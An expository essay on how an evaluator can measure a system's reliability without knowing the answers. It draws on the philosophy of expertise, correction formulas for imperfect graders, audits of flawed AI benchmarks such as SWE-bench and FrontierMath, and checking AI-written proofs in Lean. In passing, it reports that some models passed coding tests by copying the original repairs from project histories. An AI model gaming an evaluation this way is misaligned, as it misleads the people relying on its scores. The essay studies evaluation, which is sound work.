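# Measuring a system's reliability when the evaluator cannot tell its true answers from its false ones

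## What reliability is, and two ways of finding it out

The reliability of a system, which may be a person, an instrument or an AI model, is the share of its answers that are true. The question of how an outsider can learn a system's reliability arises in the philosophy of expertise, in statistics and, more recently, in AI testing. Suppose a system answers 100 yes/no questions, and an evaluator, meaning whoever judges the system, wants to know how many of the answers are true. If she knows the right answer to every question, she can mark them all and count, say, 80 true answers, which gives a reliability of 80%. If she knows the right answers to only 40 of the questions, and the system got 34 of those right, she can report 85% for the 40, but the total for all 100 could be anything from 34 to 94. If she knows none of the right answers, she cannot mark any of the system's answers, and coin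 tosses could have produced a similar-looking list of yeses and noes.

Marking a system's answers true or false and counting them is direct measurement. An evaluator who cannot do that has to go by something else: how long the system trained, how sure it claims to be, whether a second system gives the same answers. Each of these is a proxy, something she can observe without knowing the right answers and that she takes to vary with reliability. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime and has no view of her own about who did it, so she cannot mark either account. But other people may be able to tell her whether each witness was at the scene, and she can learn how each did on a test of eyesight. (The eyesight test is a direct measurement, though of something else. Whoever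 ran it knew which letters were on the chart.)

### What the percentage leaves out

Psychologists who design tests use the word "reliability" to mean repeatability, or getting the same result when one measures again. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is perfectly repeatable, but its reliability in the sense that matters here is zero, because it never gives the correct weight.

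A reliability of 80% describes the whole batch of answers, so it doesn't settle whether the answer to question 37 is true. An evaluator who knows nothing else about question 37 can reasonably put the chance that its answer is true at 80%. But the answer is either true or false, and even a very unreliable system will get some questions right.

Trustworthiness is broader than reliability. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), the British philosopher Edward Craig asked what people want from an informant. His list, as set out in Kusch and McKenna's *The genealogical method in epistemology* (2018), includes being likely enough to be right, honest, within reach, intelligible and able to convince. A witness who knows what happened and lies about it has low reliability, because reliability is measured from his answers, not his private beliefs. An honest witness with bad eyes may be no more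 reliable. A count of true answers can miss selective lying. A witness who tells the truth on 99 questions and lies on the one where he has money at stake scores 99%, even though nobody should trust him about the money.

The percentage also doesn't reflect how often a system declines to answer. In *Experts*, Grundmann points out that someone who suspends judgment on nearly everything can be highly reliable about a subject without being an expert in it. If a system answers three of the 100 questions correctly and declines the other 97, its reliability is 100%. An evaluator who reports that figure should also report that the system answered only three questions.

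### Reliability over which questions?

Measured reliability also depends on which questions are chosen. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, addresses this problem for reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when it comes from a reliable process. He measures reliability as the share of a process's beliefs that are true, and asks which occasions should be counted. One of his examples is a type of program that classifies faces by gender. Accuracy was about 99% on white men but 65.3% on the group with the lowest accuracy, where guessing would have given about 50%.

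The reliability of such a program depends on the mix of faces in the test set. It would be about 82% with equal numbers from those two groups and nearly 96% with nine white men for every one person from the other group, even though the program is the same.

In an experiment that Buijsman cites, researchers showed a vision model pictures of vehicles in many poses. The model recognised a school bus and a motor scooter in their usual positions with complete confidence. But it mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplow and an overturned fire truck for a bobsled, and across the possible poses it was wrong 97% of the time. A test on ordinary photographs, in which most vehicles stand on their wheels, would have revealed very few of these errors. Accuracy can also change over time. Programs that had forecast shoppers' demand accurately made large errors when the covid-19 pandemic started and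 people bought far more hand gel and face masks.

One response is to ask for the widest possible range, which is every input the system could receive. Buijsman rejects this because almost no machine-learning system would pass. Many arrangements of pixels are nonsense, such as pure static, and vision models typically cannot answer "none of these". He thinks people can still be justified in believing such models on the inputs the models handle well, so the range has to be smaller.

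But the range can be made too small. Someone who "multiplies" by adding gets 2 × 2 right, but no other pair of positive whole numbers. The method is 100% reliable if the range includes only 2 × 2. Buijsman, who takes the example from the philosopher Jack Lyons, replies that the range must be chosen without looking at where the method succeeds, and that it needs some minimum size.

His own proposal limits the range in two ways. First, the inputs should be similar to the one in question. For a photograph of a given face, these would be photographs of faces that look broadly like it. Second, the answers should be about the same kind of thing. To judge a model's claim that a picture shows a hammer, one counts both the pictures where the model reports a hammer and the pictures that show one, including those where the model missed it. Counting the misses is important. If 5 scans in 100 show a tumour,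 a system that answers "no tumour" to every scan is 95% reliable overall, but its reliability over those 5 scans is zero.

Buijsman wants the ranges of similar cases to be "reasonably large, but not too large", which is plausible but hard to apply. He is asking whether one particular belief is justified, though, and an evaluator may have a different purpose. If she is buying a program for a whole population, she can reasonably use its average reliability over that population. That average is the wrong figure for one person in the photographs, who would do better to ask how reliable the program is on faces like their own. Both need to know what range of cases a percentage covers before they can use it.

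### The examiner and the inquirer

Goldman traces the doubt about whether an outsider can judge an expert to Plato's *Charmides*. In W. R. M. Lamb's 1927 translation, Socrates and Critias discuss the idea that temperance is a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Someone who had it should also be able to examine other people's claims to knowledge. Socrates asks (170d–e) whether such a person could tell a real doctor from a pretender, and concludes that he could not. Testing a doctor as a doctor means looking at cases of health and disease, and asking whether what he says about them is true and whether what he does is right. Nobody can investigate either question without knowing medicine, so the tester would have to be a doctor as well as temperate.

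Socrates requires the person testing a doctor to share the doctor's craft, but not to be a better doctor. He says that craftsmen can usually recognise a fellow craftsman. The only test he considers in this passage is direct measurement, in which the tester marks the doctor's words and treatments one by one. He does not consider where the doctor trained or who taught him. If those facts vary with medical skill, a layperson could use them as evidence, which Socrates has not ruled out.

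In what Bernard Williams called the examiner situation ("Deciding to Believe", 1973), I already know that something is true, someone else asserts it, and I ask whether they really know it or merely believe it. Williams thought philosophers had spent too long on this case. Usually we do not know the answer and are looking for somebody who does.

Craig adopted the contrast and built a theory of knowledge around the inquirer, whom Williams thought philosophers had neglected. On his account, people have a concept of knowledge because they need to pick out good informants before they know the answer. To do this, the inquirer needs what Craig calls an "indicator property". Kusch and McKenna explain it with a village that fears tigers. A villager on the ground cannot see whether a tiger is coming, but she can see that Fred is at the top of a tree, which is closely and regularly associated with being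 right about approaching tigers. Inquirers usually have to rely on several such properties together, and Kusch and McKenna note that there are many in medicine.

An indicator property is in effect a proxy. Being up a tree is a good sign that a villager is right about tigers, but not about the price of grain, so a proxy has a limited range, just as reliability does. The villagers can discover that the sign is good because they can see whether the tiger turns up. It is much harder to see how anyone could discover this for questions where no outcome is ever observed.

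At a later stage of Craig's story, people start to recommend informants to each other, and a recommendation becomes an indicator property of its own. The inquirer may never see the tree herself. She has somebody's word that Fred is good on tigers, and she must decide how far to trust it. Judges face the same difficulty when they decide whether to issue a search warrant based on an informant's tip. *Probable Cause*, a legal guide from the Alameda County District Attorney's Office, warns police officers not to write that an informant is "reliable", "tested" or "honest", because the judge should draw those conclusions from facts the officer supplies. An officer's bare assertion about past tips will not establish a good track record either. A judge who accepted the word "reliable" would be relying on an evaluation that she had not made and could not inspect.

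### Kitcher's calibration

Goldman describes the philosopher Philip Kitcher's (1993) account of how scientists judge other scientists, a process Kitcher calls calibration. In direct calibration, a scientist compares the other person's views with her own opinions on the subject and grants authority according to how well they match. In indirect calibration, she uses the opinions of other scientists whom she has already checked by direct calibration.

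Suppose a chemist, Ada, has opinions on 50 questions in her field, and Ben agrees with her on 47 of them, so she concludes that Ben is reliable. Carl works on crystals. Ada has no opinions about crystals, but Ben does, and Carl nearly always agrees with him, so Ada concludes that Carl is reliable too. This method is indirect, because she never compares Carl's views with her own. But she is still marking Carl's answers against an answer key, so it is not measurement by proxy. The key is Ben's opinions, which she uses only because they matched hers. Without her own opinions about chemistry, she would have no way to start, as is clear from Goldman's discussion.

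Calibration is only as accurate as the opinions it relies on. Two eighteenth-century chemists who both accepted the false theory that burning things give off a special substance, phlogiston, would have rated each other as highly reliable on combustion. Errors in an answer key distort the count, and Ada has no independent way to check hers.

Goldman is mainly concerned with novices, who cannot calibrate in either way. A novice has no opinions in the field, or does not trust her opinions enough to judge a specialist by them. She therefore has to rely on evidence other than her own view of the subject, and Goldman lists five sources of such evidence.

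### What "epistemically superior" can mean

People use "epistemically superior" for at least three different advantages, and someone can have one of them without the others. So even if an evaluator must know the answers to mark them, it doesn't follow that she must be epistemically superior in every sense to the system she measures.

An evaluator can be better than the system in three ways. It can be more capable in general, so that it knows more, reasons better and learns faster. It can be right more often about the particular questions at issue. Or it can be better able to check the particular answers the system has given. A distinguished physicist is more capable than most people at most intellectual tasks, but a bus driver knows better where the number 12 stops. The physicist's general ability is of little use for marking a list of bus stops, so the driver should do it.

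An example from Grundmann separates the advantages further. Max knows no complex mathematics and cannot produce a proof, but his close friend Andrew is a world-famous mathematician who immediately answers any mathematical question he asks. Max can therefore get true answers to almost any mathematical question, far more than most people can. Grundmann denies that this makes him an expert, since he can do no complex mathematics on his own. His lack of expertise hardly matters for direct measurement. He can get the right answers from Andrew, compare them with students' final answers, and count the matches, and his percentages will be about as accurate as a professor's. But he cannot judge whether a student's proof is valid without Andrew's help. He also cannot measure Andrew's reliability this way, because the answers he would check against come from Andrew.

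The advantage Max borrows is the relevant one for counting true answers. For measuring reliability, an evaluator is epistemically superior to a system when she is more likely than the system to be right about the questions at issue. General ability often brings this advantage, but not always. The ability to check answers is different, because a person can have it even for questions she would have got wrong. Someone who has failed for an hour to finish a sudoku can confirm a completed grid in a minute or two by checking each row, column and box.

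## Why grading a system's answers requires knowing them

A completed sudoku carries its own proof, but most answers do not. To mark them, an evaluator has to compare them with her own answers or with an answer key that somebody else wrote. It seems to follow that she must know more than the system she is marking. The argument runs like this:

1. A system's reliability is the share of its answers that are true.
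2. To count the true answers, an evaluator has to sort them from the false ones.
3. Any answer that she sorts wrongly, she also counts wrongly.
4. So her count is right only if she is right about the questions on which the system might be wrong.

If the argument is sound, the evaluator must know more than the system does, so nobody could measure the reliability of the best system in a field.

Step 1 only defines reliability, and steps 2 and 3 describe what marking involves. Step 4 also seems sound, because an evaluator's ignorance distorts the count in both directions. She marks a false answer true if she believes it, and a true answer false if she disbelieves it.

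Developers of AI models run into this problem regularly. They used to call a fraud-detection model good if its verdicts matched those of professional fraud analysts. But this comparison penalizes a model for catching fraud the analysts missed, so it stops working once the model is better than the analysts. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, the engineer Chip Huyen compares the developers to a student who has to evaluate the teacher's solution. She notes that most people can tell when a first grader's maths is wrong, but few can do the same for a PhD-level solution. The philosopher John Hardwig, whose view Goldman discusses, called a layperson's reliance on an expert "blind".

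### Judging downwards

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans came to a similar view in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). They call the ability to judge experts "meta-expertise", and they distinguish judges who understand the subject from judges who don't. According to a set of reading notes on their work, *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a judge without that understanding relies on ordinary social experience, as people do when they choose between politicians or salespeople. A judge who understands the subject can assess what the expert says, but Collins and Evans hold that this is reliable only when the judge's expertise equals or exceeds the expert's. They call this "downward discrimination", and the notes give peer review as an example.

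A chess club player can see that a beginner has blundered, but she cannot tell whether a grandmaster's move that she can't explain is a blunder or the best move on the board.

"Downwards" here refers to understanding, not manual skill. In another example from the notes, an architect who has never laid a tile can still recommend tiles. Peer review is a slightly awkward example, though, because a reviewer is usually the author's equal. Equals make mistakes in different places, so the reviewer will sometimes be wrong where the author is right. Collins and Evans therefore allow some judging that step 4 would rule out. How much harm it does depends on the numbers.

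### An 80% examiner and a 95% system

Suppose that every question has a yes/no answer. The system is right with probability s and the evaluator with probability e. Suppose also that their errors are conditionally independent, which means that, once the true answer is fixed, an error by one of them makes an error by the other neither more nor less likely. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so the two give the same answer when both are right and also when both are wrong. The agreement rate is

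a = se + (1 − s)(1 − e)

If the evaluator is right 80% of the time and the system 95%, the expected counts over 100 questions are these:

| | System right | System wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator right | 76 | 4 |
| Evaluator wrong | 19 | 1 |

If an evaluator answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a system answers 95 correctly, their answers might match on 77. Grading the system against her own answers, she would then report a reliability of 77%, which makes the system look less reliable than she is. Of the 23 answers she marks wrong, 19 are correct and differ from hers only because she made an error. She also misses one of the system's five errors because she made the same one. Even a perfect system would score only 80%, since she would mark it wrong on every question she got wrong.

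An evaluator cannot detect this problem from the agreement rate. Swapping e and s in the formula leaves a unchanged, so an evaluator who is right 95% of the time and grades a system that is right 80% of the time will also report 77%. Many other pairs have an expected agreement rate of about 77%, including a perfect evaluator and a 77% system, a 90% evaluator and an 84% system, two parties who are each right about 87% of the time, and a 77% evaluator and a perfect system. An evaluator who observes that rate and assumes she is less accurate must therefore conclude that the system is more accurate.

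### Subtracting the evaluator's errors

So far the evaluator has counted every disagreement as the system's error. If she knows how often she is wrong, she can correct for her own errors instead, just as someone whose bathroom scale reads three kilos too heavy can subtract three kilos.

The agreement formula can be rearranged as a = (1 − e) + s(2e − 1). With e at 0.80, this becomes a = 0.20 + 0.60s. A system that got everything wrong would still agree with the evaluator on 20% of the questions, and a system that got everything right would agree on 80%. Her marks therefore run from 20 to 80 instead of from 0 to 100. A mark of 77 is 57 points along a scale of 60, and 57/60 is 95%. In general,

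s = (a + e − 1) / (2e − 1)

Epidemiologists have used this kind of correction for decades. A screening test gives some healthy people a positive result and some sick people a negative one, so the share of positive results in a town is not the share of people who are ill. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges, which are AI models that grade the answers of other models. The estimated share of true answers is

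(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the share of answers that the judge marks true, q₁ is the chance that it marks a true answer true (its sensitivity), and q₀ is the chance that it marks a false answer false (its specificity). In the yes/no case, an evaluator marks an answer correctly exactly when her own answer is right. Both chances are then equal to e, and the formula reduces to the one above.

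Step 4 of the argument is therefore too strong, since the evaluator can measure the reliability of a system that is better than she is. She still marks 20 of the 100 answers wrongly, and she cannot tell which of her 23 crosses are undeserved. But she can work out that about 19 of them are, so she can correctly estimate how many of the answers are correct.

### What the correction costs

The correction magnifies chance variation. Over 100 questions, the agreement rate in the example has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The correction stretches a 60-point scale to 100 points by dividing by 2e − 1, or 0.6, which raises the standard error of the estimate to 7 points. With a perfect answer key, it would have been about 2. To match that precision, the 80%-accurate evaluator would need roughly ten times as many questions. If she agreed with the system on 83 questions instead of 77,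 the formula would give a reliability of 105%.

The standard error grows quickly as the evaluator gets closer to guessing. At an accuracy of 55%, it is about 50 points over 100 questions, so the estimate is useless. At 50%, the formula divides by zero, because an evaluator who guesses agrees with every system half the time. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) measures a judge's quality by its sensitivity plus its specificity minus one, which is 2e − 1 here, and notes that the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of this quantity. The paper adds that epidemiologists have long warned against applying the correction indiscriminately.

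Asking more questions reduces chance variation, but it doesn't correct for errors that the evaluator and the system share. Suppose she knows that she gets 20 questions in 100 wrong and agrees with the system on 77, but doesn't know whether their errors are independent. Let w be the number of questions that both get wrong. The system is then right on the other 20 − w questions that she gets wrong and on 77 − w of the questions on which they agree, for a total of 97 − 2w right answers.

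If the errors are independent, w is 1 and the system's reliability is 95%. But w could be anywhere from 0 to 20, which puts the system's reliability anywhere from 97% down to 57%. In general, s lies between |a + e − 1| and 1 − |a − e|. Each shared error lowers the system's reliability by two percentage points, and with nine or more, the system is less reliable than the evaluator. Shared errors are common. Two people who learned from the same textbook will repeat its mistakes, as two chemists taught the phlogiston theory would have.

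Finally, the evaluator needs a source for the 80% figure. She cannot calculate it from her agreement with the system without knowing s. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a model judge's error rates from a calibration set, which consists of answers whose correctness someone has already established. So someone still has to know which answers are correct, at least for part of the batch.

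A small calibration set will not get her far. If the evaluator answers 50 such questions and gets 40 right, her true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 69% to 91%. With an agreement rate of 77%, an accuracy of 91% would put the system at 83%, an accuracy of 77% would make the system perfect, and anything lower is impossible on the assumption of independence. All she can conclude is that the system is probably at least 83% reliable. Even this supposes that she does as well on the remaining questions as on the 50, which is doubtful if the remaining ones are harder. (A third source whose errors were independent of the other two would offer another way in, since three sources have three agreement rates between them.)

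An evaluator can therefore measure a system's reliability by marking its answers even if she is no more likely than the system to be right. But she must do better than a coin toss, know how often she is right on questions of this kind, know how her errors relate to the system's, and have enough questions. Unless she can learn her own accuracy in some other way, someone, not necessarily the evaluator, must also know the answers to a sample of the questions.

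### Errors in the answer key

In AI testing, an answer key usually serves as the evaluator. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a key, so the person running it doesn't need to know the subject. People who report the scores normally treat the key as perfect, but three audits in 2026 showed that it can be far from perfect.

Two of the audits concern coding. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, consists of 500 tasks, each based on a problem reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system has to write a patch (a code change) that fixes the problem, and hidden tests determine whether the patch passes. These tests serve as the answer key and come from the repair that the project's programmers made at the time. Three experts independently reviewed each task before OpenAI included it.

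OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team re-checked every fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 tasks had serious faults. In 35.5%, a patch could pass only if it was built in one particular way. In 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task description never mentioned. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description, so a correct solution that uses a different name will fail.

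OpenAI chose these tasks because a model had trouble with them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the result therefore shows how tests go wrong, but not how often they do across the whole benchmark. If the 362 tasks outside the audit were all sound, about 16% of the benchmark's tasks would be flawed. OpenAI also had a stake in the result, since it built the benchmark and sells models that are judged by it.

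Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, provide an outside check on all 500 tasks. They gave two model judges each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both judges answered no for 23% of the tasks. To measure the judges' accuracy, Aggarwal and Hu tested them on 206 tasks that earlier human reviews and other results had classified. The pair flagged 89% of the tasks with over-strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. Correcting for these error rates with the Rogan–Gladen formula barely changes the 23%. However, the 206 tasks were fairly clear cases, such as those on which all three human reviewers had agreed, and the judges may do worse on borderline ones.

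Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the tests on the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed. Of these, 61% now passed, enough to raise some systems' scores by up to 12 percentage points. Some of those patches may be wrong and have passed only because the tests were looser. When they made the model loosen the tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed too.

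The tests also accept wrong patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for half of the same 500 tasks and found that about one in five of the previously passing patches from the 30 best systems were wrong. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that the researchers first had to revise or remove new tests on 53 tasks because those tests were tied to one particular fix.

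When OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark developed by Scale AI. It withdrew that recommendation less than five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a post that The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to July 8, 2026. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspect. AI agents investigated those 286, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken. Five software engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The other 445 tasks got no such review, so the counts leave out any faults the filter missed.

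Aggarwal and Hu flagged 35% of the same 731 tasks for over-strict tests alone. Their judges had caught only 78% of the known cases on this benchmark, and correcting for the missed cases would raise the figure to about 42%. But the correction uses the judges' false-alarm rate from SWE-bench Verified, because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks that they could safely call sound.

Correcting a faulty benchmark's scores with the same formula can fail, as SWE-bench Pro shows. Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, drew 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks at random and had a model judge re-mark the patches. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that correct patches failed the tests 24% of the time and wrong ones passed 8.5% of the time. At those rates, a perfect system would pass only 76% of the tasks. Yet OpenAI gives a best pass rate of 80.3% on the public tasks, which the formula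 converts to a reliability of 106%.

Thirty tasks is a small sample, and the model judge may have been wrong about some of the patches. There is also good reason to doubt that the errors were independent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. A copy of the original repair passes even an unfairly strict test, because the test came with that repair.

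The faults in SWE-bench Verified's answer key favoured systems that had seen the original repairs. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that auditors considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from a later version of the software.

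The third audit concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI launched in November 2024. Its problems, written by more than 60 mathematicians, typically take a specialist hours or days. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, looked at some of the hardest and said he had "no idea how to solve" them. A program can still mark the answers by comparing them with the key. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) reported in *FrontierMath* that expert mathematicians had reviewed every problem, and that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated the error rate in the original release at 7%.

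Both figures were far too low. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and promised a thorough human review. The corrected version followed on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. Epoch AI audited its own benchmark, which OpenAI had paid for.

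According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), every model's score went up and the ranking stayed much the same. This is unsurprising because the answers to FrontierMath problems are large numbers or complicated expressions, so a system's wrong answer will almost never match a wrong answer in the key. Errors in the key can therefore only lower a score, and if they are independent of the systems' errors, they lower every score by the same proportion. By contrast, the coding tests also accept wrong patches, and Yu and colleagues' stricter tests changed the ranking of the systems.

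The expert reviewers in 2024 missed most of the errors that the AI-assisted review found. The people who completed that review in 2026 had a model to flag possible errors and had to decide whether each one was real, which can be much easier than solving the problem.

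## How a less capable evaluator can still check the answers

An evaluator who is less capable than the system she is judging can still check its answer if she has an advantage on that particular answer. Checking the answer may take less skill than finding it, just as a driver who cannot repair an engine can still hear whether it starts. Later events may show whether the answer was right, or somebody else may already know the correct one. She may also have help finding flaws in the system's argument.

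### When checking is easier than finding

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes 23 divisions if you try the prime numbers in order. If a system gives the answer 83 × 97, an evaluator can confirm it with one multiplication. When the factors are primes with hundreds of digits each, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but nobody has published a way to find them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

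The easy check works only for some answers. If the system had said that 8,051 has no such factors, the evaluator would have had nothing to multiply and would have had to search for them herself.

Computer programs are also fairly easy to check, because the evaluator can run them. Huyen's example is a program that should find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The evaluator enters 15 and 20 and sees whether it returns 5. One test is not enough, since a program that just subtracts 15 from 20 would also pass, but more tests make it less likely that a wrong program passes by accident. Huyen contrasts this with the summary of a book. Anyone can reject gibberish, but the evaluator may have to read the book to find the errors in a coherent summary, and checking it is then about as much work as writing it.

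A mathematical proof is normally closer to the book summary, because a referee has to follow it line by line. Proof checkers can take over that work. Lean, the best known of them, is a programming language in which an author writes a theorem and its proof, and the computer confirms that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check works the same way whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof, and the person running the program doesn't need to be able to follow it.

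On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and came from a test in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), and OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. OpenAI had been more careful in August, when it helped put the proofs for its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* into Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

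Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Infobae also reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is worried about the results without Lean proofs.

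Suppose an evaluator who knows no research mathematics wants to measure the model's reliability from this release. About 156 of the 372 main results have Lean proofs. If she accepts those and knows nothing about the other 216, she can conclude that at least 42% of the main results are true, and the real figure could be close to 100%. The three withdrawals don't give her an error rate, because nobody had checked all the remaining manuscripts. She also has no information about the roughly 3,600 problems for which OpenAI published nothing. Sutherland wants the company to publish those too.

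Even the 42% depends on whether the formal statements say what the mathematicians meant, which Lean cannot check. Fermat's last theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. If someone forgets the word "positive" when typing it into Lean, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and a system could disprove the typed statement, with Lean accepting the proof, even though the theorem is true. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original ones. Mistakes of this kind are common enough that the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures*, Google DeepMind's library of mathematical problems stated in Lean, ask contributors to report and fix them. Someone who understands the subject has to read the statement and the definitions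 it uses, though that is usually much less work than reading the proof.

The Lean proof can also differ from the proof in the manuscript. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a bad argument for a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the correct value is 1. When they asked ChatGPT to put the argument into Lean, it used the right factorisation instead, and Lean accepted the result. Lean's acceptance therefore did not confirm the original argument.

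Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof, announced in September, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The paper bounds one function using four more derivatives of another function than the bound itself covers. The closest Lean version uses five more, so it proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

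This mismatch is harmless for an evaluator who is only counting true theorems, because the Lean proof is enough to show that the theorem is true. It matters to a mathematician who wants to use one of the paper's intermediate results, which Lean may never have checked in that form. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm could translate all mathematical prose faithfully. Their claim is about the worst case, so it doesn't indicate how often translations of ordinary papers go wrong.

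An easy check is also of little use if it doesn't cover the answers that matter. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought seven were notable, and only one of the seven had a Lean proof. Somebody has to read the other six, which may not be possible. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible.

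The evaluator also needs access to the answer. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles and forces, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee said it "would like to be convinced that it is correct" before releasing the proof, and outsiders cannot check it until then.

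### Waiting to find out

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to a field of expertise and a layperson cannot tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. If she can tell, it is exoteric. The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. His example is the statement that there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on April 22, 2130. When Goldman was writing, around 2000, people without training in astronomy could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to tell on the day.

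People in Santa Fe in 2130 will be in a better position than the astronomer to know whether her prediction was right, simply because they live later. They don't need to know more astronomy than she does.

The wait can be much shorter for repairs, which Goldman also mentions. A car owner may have no idea what is wrong with her car, but she can watch a mechanic fix it and see that it runs again. Goldman adds that the repaired thing should recover faster than it would have without treatment. This condition matters little for cars, which rarely mend themselves, but it is important in medicine. Most colds go away whatever the doctor prescribes, so a patient who recovers can't tell from that whether the prescription was right. She would need to know how similar patients did without it.

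The evaluator also has to consider luck. Someone who answers ten yes/no questions by tossing a coin will get them all right about once in 1,024 tries. A forecaster who gets all ten right has given some evidence of skill, unless the evaluator picked her out of a thousand forecasters because of her record, since about one in a thousand would do as well by guessing. Goldman points out that luck is a poor explanation when a question has a huge number of possible answers. A doctor choosing among tens of thousands of medicines is unlikely to guess the right one, and engineers are unlikely to land a spaceship on the moon by luck.

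Forecasting tests for AI models work in the same way. ForecastBench (Karger et al., 2024) consists of questions about events that have not yet happened, so no model can have seen the answers during training. The organisers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. In the 2024 results, expert human forecasters did better than the best model, though a comparison this old is weak evidence about current models.

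Scoring is a little different here because forecasters usually give probabilities. If someone gives rain a 70% chance and it stays dry, the forecast has not been shown false. A common measure is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower scores are better. The evaluator therefore learns how good the forecasts were on average, which is related to the share of true answers but not the same.

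An evaluator who waits for the answers to become known may get the result too late to use it. Goldman notes that a juror has no opportunity to look up the expert witnesses' track records. Also, if an AI model answers a question about 2035, its developer will almost certainly have replaced it by the time the answer is known, so the evaluator will have measured a system that nobody uses any more.

### When somebody else has the answers

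The evaluator doesn't have to wait if someone else already knows the answer. First Proof, a set of ten research problems in mathematics, works this way. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says at least a couple of the problems had been open for years before their authors solved them. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten in February. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after feedback from experts, OpenAI thought at least five of the model's attempts were probably correct, but that another attempt it had been confident about turned out to be wrong.

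Marking was not easy even with a solution in hand. An author who has proved a theorem knows it is true, but she still has to read someone else's proof of it, because that proof may contain a mistake. With a multiple-choice question, she could just compare the letter chosen with the correct one.

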